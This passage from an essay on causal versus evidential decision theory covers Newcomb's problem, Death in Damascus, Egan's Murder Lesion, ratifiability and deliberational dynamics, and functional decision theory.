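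Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, objects to the claim that the predictor favors the irrational. A being that rewarded people for listing their options in English and picking the last in alphabetical order would be rewarding a particular way of reasoning. Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, however they arrive at that choice. This is a fair objection to the word "irrationality", but Gibbard and Harper's answer does not depend on that word. They can reply that the reward depends on an earlier prediction, which a person's choice now does not affect.

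### Would the million have been there?

The calculation relies on the claim that the million's presence is causally independent of the choice, as Gibbard and Harper define causal independence. But with such a reliable predictor, someone who takes both boxes might say, "If I had taken only one, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the million would have been there." This is a backtracking counterfactual because it supposes that the past would have been different if the person had acted differently. If the formula uses backtracking counterfactuals, taking one box has the higher expected utility.

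In *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's paradox*, Hunter and Richter (1978) dispute Gibbard and Harper's claims about which counterfactuals are true and how probable they are. They argue that the method therefore fails to represent rational choice. *The philosopher's paradox* lists them among the critics of causal decision theory, separately from the proponents of taking one box.

Dorst (2013) gives an argument of this kind in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*. Suppose the predictor is right in every nearby possible world where the person faces the choice. Taking one box is not far-fetched, so the person does it in some of these worlds. In the closest of them, the predictor has foreseen it and the million is there. So "if I took one box, the million would be there" is true, and by the same reasoning so is "if I took both, the million would not be there". The million's presence then fails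 the test for causal independence, and the U-utilities are $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both.

Dorst supposes that the predictor is right in nearby worlds because the person could not otherwise be so confident in the prediction. If the person thought the prediction was wrong in many of these worlds, he would have to allow that he might be in one of them.

But this depends on which worlds count as close. Lewis's account holds the past fixed. If someone is going to take both boxes, as predicted, then in the closest world where he takes only one, the prediction is the same and the opaque box is still empty. The predictor is wrong in that world, but the person can be confident that he isn't in it, because he thinks people rarely take one box when predicted to take both. So he can trust the prediction and still believe it would have been wrong if he had chosen differently.

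Dorst agrees that the choice does not cause the million to be there, and concludes that Gibbard and Harper have defined causal independence badly. In another example, a person's only chance ever to go to the zoo is today. If he goes, then a year ago he was a year away from going to the zoo, and if he stays at home, he was not. That fact about last year fails the test for causal independence, although nothing he does today can cause it, so the definition needs some restriction. Gallow notes that Lewis used states that describe occurrences distinct from the choice. This would exclude the fact about last year, which is partly about what the person does today, but not the predictor's placing of the million, which is a separate event.

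Gibbard and Harper can avoid the dispute by stipulating that their conditional never backtracks. According to Gallow, Skyrms distrusted the ambiguity of ordinary counterfactuals and likewise used a regimented kind that holds fixed everything except the choice and what it influences. On that reading, "if I took one box, the million would be there" is true only if the million is already there.

*Two-boxing is irrational* allows the stipulation but denies that a conditional defined this way can justify a choice by itself. Someone who has decided to take both boxes aims only to get more than he would get by taking one. *Two-boxing is irrational* accepts that people can have such aims. For example, a businessman wants to make more than his rival would have made in his place, and believes that the rival would have made $1 million. He therefore aims to make more than $1 million, which is a reason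 to turn down an easy deal worth $900,000. The proposed principle is that an aim that can be stated only with a counterfactual justifies an act only if it leads, in this way, to a second aim that can be stated without one, and the act achieves that second aim.

The person who has decided to take both boxes believes that the opaque box is empty and that he would get nothing by taking it alone, so his aim becomes to get more than nothing. But he must also admit that if he does take only the opaque box, he will almost certainly get a million, so taking one box would achieve that aim too. Someone who has decided to take one box aims to get a million and does not expect to get it by taking both.

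A two-boxer can reject the principle, and Solomon's case gives some reason to do so. Solomon can say that he aims to have Bathsheba, which he will not achieve by abstaining. But suppose he cares about her and his throne only for what they add to his total happiness, just as the person with the boxes cares only about the total sum of money. Sending for her is evidence that he will be less happy than if he abstains, so the only aim left to him is to be happier than he would be if he abstained. The principle then rules out sending for her, although doing so still adds to his happiness and does nothing to provoke a revolt. It is hard to see why it should matter whether he thinks of the two goods separately or together.

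A one-boxer who wants Solomon to send for Bathsheba can return to the tickle defense. Solomon may already know from his desire everything he could learn about his charisma from his choice. But the predictor responds to the final choice, so, as AlexMennen points out in the comments, the choice is still relevant evidence even after someone notices that they are inclined to take both boxes. Evidential decision theorists can use this real difference between the two cases to explain why they treat them differently. For Gibbard and Harper, it is only a difference in how much the choice reveals, since Solomon cannot change his charisma by abstaining and nobody can put a million dollars in the box by leaving a thousand behind.

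## What does Death in Damascus show?

In Newcomb's problem, a person who maximizes U-utility and decides to take both boxes has no reason to change his mind. Gibbard and Harper also describe a case in which every decision gives the person a reason to change his mind.

A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man the next day. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) dates versions of the story to the ninth century or earlier. As a child, Gibbard heard it from his mother. The story appears in the published paper but not in the free online draft, according to *Death in Damascus*, a page of notes on the case.

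To turn the story into a decision problem, suppose the man knows how Death works. Death keeps an appointment book that lists a city and a time for each person, and a person dies if and only if he is in that city at that time. Death fills in the book weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions. Whether the man goes to Aleppo or stays in Damascus, his choice is strong evidence that his appointment is in that city. But the entry is already in the book, and he cannot change it.

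Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0, and the predictions are right 90% of the time for either city. If a man is 80% sure he will go to Aleppo, his credence that his appointment is in Damascus is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. Going to Aleppo would save him only if the appointment is in Damascus, so going scores 0.26 and staying scores 0.74.

| Credence that he will go to Aleppo | U-utility of going | U-utility of staying |
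|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The more he leans towards one city, the better the other looks, a problem called decision instability. The V-utility of each act is 0.1 whatever he expects to do, so evidential decision theory rates the two cities equally bad and gives him no reason to waver.

### What changes when a person decides

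Before presenting the case, Gibbard and Harper remark that someone who decides what to do learns what he will do and adjusts his other credences to fit. Because P(A □→ S | A) = P(S | A), the U-utility of the act he has decided on then equals the V-utility it had beforehand. This does not hold for the acts he has rejected. In the top row of the table, where the man has decided on Aleppo, going has a U-utility of 0.1, the same as its V-utility, but staying has a U-utility of 0.9 and a V-utility of only 0.1.

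The two kinds of expected utility therefore still rank acts differently after a person has decided what to do. In Newcomb's problem, someone who has decided to take both boxes still prefers taking both if he maximizes U-utility, but would prefer taking only one if he maximized V-utility.

An act is ratifiable if it still looks best supposing one has decided to do it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, but neither going to Aleppo nor staying in Damascus is. Gibbard and Harper insisted that the two kinds of expected utility remain distinct after a decision. They did not treat the equality of the two for the chosen act as a threat to their theory, though later critics did.

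### Murder Lesion

Andy Egan, in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007), accepts that one should take both boxes but rejects causal decision theory because of cases like this one. Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. Hitting him would be very good for her, and missing would be very bad. She is a trained shot and fairly sure she will not shoot. But a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, and most people who shoot have it.

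James Joyce later assigned numbers to a version of the case, as Harper (2022) reports in *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0. One person in five has the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% shoot, and they always miss; of those who don't, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Mary's initial credence that she has the lesion is 0.2, so the U-utility of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and she should shoot. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion. If she updates on her own shooting, its U-utility falls to about −16.7.

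Egan finds it obvious that Mary should not shoot. He objects that causal decision theory holds fixed an agent's initial views about what causes what, even when the agent knows that acting will change those views. The natural remedy is to use the agent's credences after acting, which means replacing P(A □→ S) with P(A □→ S | A).

Fusco, in *Counterfactuals and the Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma*, points out what this does to the theory. P(A □→ S | A) equals P(S | A), so the revised formula is simply the formula for V-utility. The remedy turns causal decision theory into evidential decision theory, and it recommends taking one box, which Egan rejects. (Fusco notes that Egan's considered view is only that the original theory is wrong, not that this one should replace it.)

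A causal decision theorist might conclude that Egan's argument is really evidential reasoning. But Fusco, who defends causal decision theory, finds the result awkward for causal decision theorists too. Egan has no reason to accept Consequence 1, the principle about counterfactuals that the proof depends on. And if the proof is right, people who look back on an act cannot distinguish having caused S from having merely given a sign of it, which Fusco considers absurd.

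The theory's defenders also cannot dismiss the moment after the act as too short to matter. In Fusco's mail version of the case, Mary considers sending Alfred a bomb. Killing him is worth 1,000 to her, killing a stranger −1,000, and doing nothing 0. The lesion now makes would-be assassins write the wrong address. Mary is 90% confident that she would write the right one, so mailing the bomb has a U-utility of 800, and she mails it. Having done so, she becomes 75% confident that she wrote the wrong address, which lowers the expected value of letting the package go through to −500. When someone offers to intercept it for $100, she accepts, and so pays $100 for a result she could have had for free by doing nothing.

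Fusco replies that Mary has no duty to defer to her later credences. Someone who chooses a message for reasons other than its truth should not afterwards treat the message as evidence that it is true. Similarly, someone who acts to gain a benefit may give her later self misleading evidence. A drawback of this reply is that it denies that people should always update on their own acts. Stalnaker assumed in his letter that they should, and so that someone who has taken both boxes ought to bet that the million is not there. Mary's story also gives no reason to think that the lesion is rarer among people who shoot for good reasons.

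Gibbard responds differently in his reply to the commentators in the same volume. He is inclined to agree with Egan that people should sometimes use the credences they expect to have after acting. But he thinks a person must use the same credences for every act they are comparing. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes then has the higher expected utility whichever credences the person uses. In Murder Lesion, the choice of credences matters. On the credences Mary would have after shooting, shooting has an expected utility of −16.7 and not shooting has 0. On the credences she would have after refraining, which include only a 1 in 19 chance of the lesion, shooting has about 7.9 and not shooting has 0. Egan's verdict relies on the first set, and he would need a reason to prefer it to the second.

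Armendt argues that Egan misstates the theory, which tells people to use their current credences, not their initial ones. Mary's initial credences favor shooting. Once she leans towards shooting, she begins to suspect that she has the lesion, and her new credences favor refraining. On this account, Egan's intuition comes from following her deliberation for only one step. If she went on, leaning towards refraining would reassure her about her aim, and shooting would look better again.

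### Deliberating until the credences settle

Joyce thinks that Mary should go on, because people should act on their assessments of expected utility only when these include all the relevant evidence freely available to them. Noticing which act currently looks better gives a person such evidence about what she will do. Ignoring it is like asking for another card in blackjack without looking at the one face down in front of you.

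So the man in Damascus should revise his credence in going to Aleppo, recalculate the U-utilities, and revise it again. One rule multiplies his credence in each act by its U-utility and divides by the average U-utility, weighted by his credences. If he starts at 0.8, going has a U-utility of 0.26 and the average is 0.356, so his new credence is 0.8 × 0.26 / 0.356, or about 0.58. The next two rounds bring it to 0.52 and 0.50. At 0.5, going and staying have the same U-utility, 0.5, and he has no reason to revise further.

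This result does not depend on the particular rule. In an appendix to Harper's chapter, Brian Skyrms proves that in problems like this one, any smooth and continuous process that always raises the credence in the better-looking act will converge on the point where the two acts tie, from any starting credence strictly between 0 and 1. The distance to the tie keeps shrinking because the credence falls if it is above that point and rises if it is below.

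Deliberation in separate steps can overshoot. If the man became certain at each step that he would do whatever currently looked better, he would switch between the two cities forever. Sona Ghosh found a milder version of this problem in her calculations for Murder Lesion. Under the rule above, with every utility raised by 30 to avoid negative numbers, Mary's credence in shooting settles at about 0.32, but under a rule that John Nash used in game theory, it ends up jumping between about 0.07 and 0.86. Skyrms shows that deliberation converges again if the deliberator notices the cycle and takes smaller steps each time round.

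Joyce says that at the tie either act is permissible and the person should just pick one. Mary may therefore shoot, which many people will find hard to accept. Joyce answers that psychologists have found systematic errors in judgments about choices, and that these errors often persist on reflection. Harper adds that a reluctance to kill may influence the intuition even when readers are supposed to set morality aside. That seems plausible for Murder Lesion, but it does not help with Death in Damascus, which raises no moral qualms.

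Frank Arntzenius (2008) goes further than Joyce and holds that an ideally rational person would be at the tie from the start. Armendt thinks neither requirement belongs to causal decision theory itself. Deliberation takes time and effort, and someone who has to stop early may rationally do whatever looks best at that moment. In practice the three views differ little, because anyone who can see that deliberation will end in a tie can skip the calculations and pick either option.

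### Does rationality require a coin?

Whichever city the man picks, he will then wish he were in the other, so his choice is unstable. He can avoid this by tossing a coin, if he has one that Death cannot predict. If he commits to the toss, he will think the appointment is equally likely to be in either city. No other choice will then look better to him, so the toss is ratifiable. Tossing the coin is also the game-theoretic solution if the man and Death are treated as opponents, since in the only equilibrium each of them picks either city with equal probability.

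Gibbard had doubts about this advice in a 1992 paper that Harper quotes at length. His example is a gene that makes people reckless about smoking and also causes them to get cancer if they smoke. Egan's Murder Lesion, which came fifteen years later, has the same structure. The more likely a person makes it that she will smoke, the more likely she is to have the gene, and at some intermediate chance of smoking, the expected utilities of smoking and not smoking are equal. Adopting that chance is only weakly ratifiable, because a person who adopts it will think that smoking, not smoking and every other mixture would be just as good. Gibbard therefore found it strange to say that a rational person must adopt this one mixture.

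Harper had long defended ratifiability as a condition on rational choice. By 2022, Joyce's arguments had led Harper to consider giving it up, with two reservations. First, he would still be unwilling to pick either city if the predictor were perfect. Second, a calculation by Ghosh seems to show that Joyce's conditions imply that Mary is certain to adopt the mixture.

The calculation does not support that conclusion. It solves three equations, one each for shooting, refraining and the mixture. The value of the mixture is by definition a weighted average of the values of the other two acts, so its equation adds no constraint and the system has infinitely many solutions. In one of them the probability of adopting the mixture is zero. Ghosh reports that changing a single digit in the thirteenth decimal place produced a different answer, as one would expect if rounding had made the solution look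 unique. This problem does not affect Harper's other reservation.

Egan gave up on ratifiability because of an example by Anil Gupta. Samantha can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or abstain. Cigar smokers would tend to be better off with cigarettes, and cigarette smokers with cigars, but both groups would be worst off abstaining. Abstainers are best off as they are. Abstaining is the only ratifiable act of the three, yet if Samantha is torn between cigars and cigarettes, she has excellent evidence that abstaining would be worst for her. Harper replies that choosing between cigars and cigarettes at random, with suitable probabilities, would also be ratifiable and clearly better. This reply defends ratifiability only for people who can randomize.

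In his 2022 reply, Gibbard calls decision instability mysterious and says he is baffled about what to say about it. He does not take a side.

### Paying for the toss

Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) asks how much the man should give up for a coin toss that Death cannot predict. The toss gives him an even chance of survival wherever Death is waiting, while going to Aleppo or staying in Damascus gives him one chance in ten. If he maximizes V-utility, he will give up anything worth less than 0.4 for the toss.

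If he maximizes U-utility, he won't pay for the toss. Exactly one of the cities is safe, so the U-utilities of going and staying add up to 1, and the higher is at least 0.5. Paying for the toss is worth 0.5 minus its price, so going or staying has a higher U-utility, whatever he expects to do. Ahmed calls this "absurd advice".

Joyce replies that the man would be paying for something he already has, since at the tie he thinks that going to Aleppo and staying each give him an even chance of survival. Whichever act he chooses will probably kill him, and the other would then have saved him, but he cannot tell which is which until he chooses. Joyce adds that the theory does recommend paying if the offer comes early enough. Suppose that the man can pay now to have a coin settle tomorrow's destination, and that if Death foresees this, Death will choose a city at random. The man should pay, because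 refusing now leads to a choice tomorrow that he will probably not survive.

The reply is consistent but still uncomfortable. Nine in ten of those who refuse the coin die, compared with half of those who take it. A man who refuses and dies also cannot give the two-boxer's excuse that no better result was available. He could have survived in the other city, and his only excuse is that he had no way of knowing which city that was.

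Schwarz raises a difficulty for the model of deliberation behind Joyce's reply. Indecision eventually causes some act, apparently by chance, and the model becomes implausible if someone can predict which act. At the tie, the man values his indecision at 0.5, the average for the two cities. But if Death can foresee with 90% accuracy how the indecision will end, only one in ten people in that state will survive. In a post also called *Dicing with death*, Schwarz distinguishes four scenarios according to what Death can predict. Two favor causal decision theory, and only one seems to favor evidential decision theory. Even in that one, Schwarz doubts that causal decision theory recommends staying undecided.

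*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) uses cases of this kind to argue against both causal and evidential decision theory. Under its alternative, functional decision theory, a person asks which output of his decision procedure would have the best results, instead of which physical act would. If Death predicts the man by modeling that procedure, a different output would have meant a different entry in the book, even though the man's choice does not cause the entry. Each city then scores 0.1, so he has no reason to keep changing his mind, and an unpredictable coin is worth paying for. Evidential decision theory gives the same advice here, but the two theories differ about King Solomon, whose charisma does not depend on the output of his decision procedure. Functional decision theory needs an account of what would have been true if a procedure had produced an output it does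 not produce, and this is at least as hard to give as an account of the counterfactuals in Gibbard and Harper's formula.
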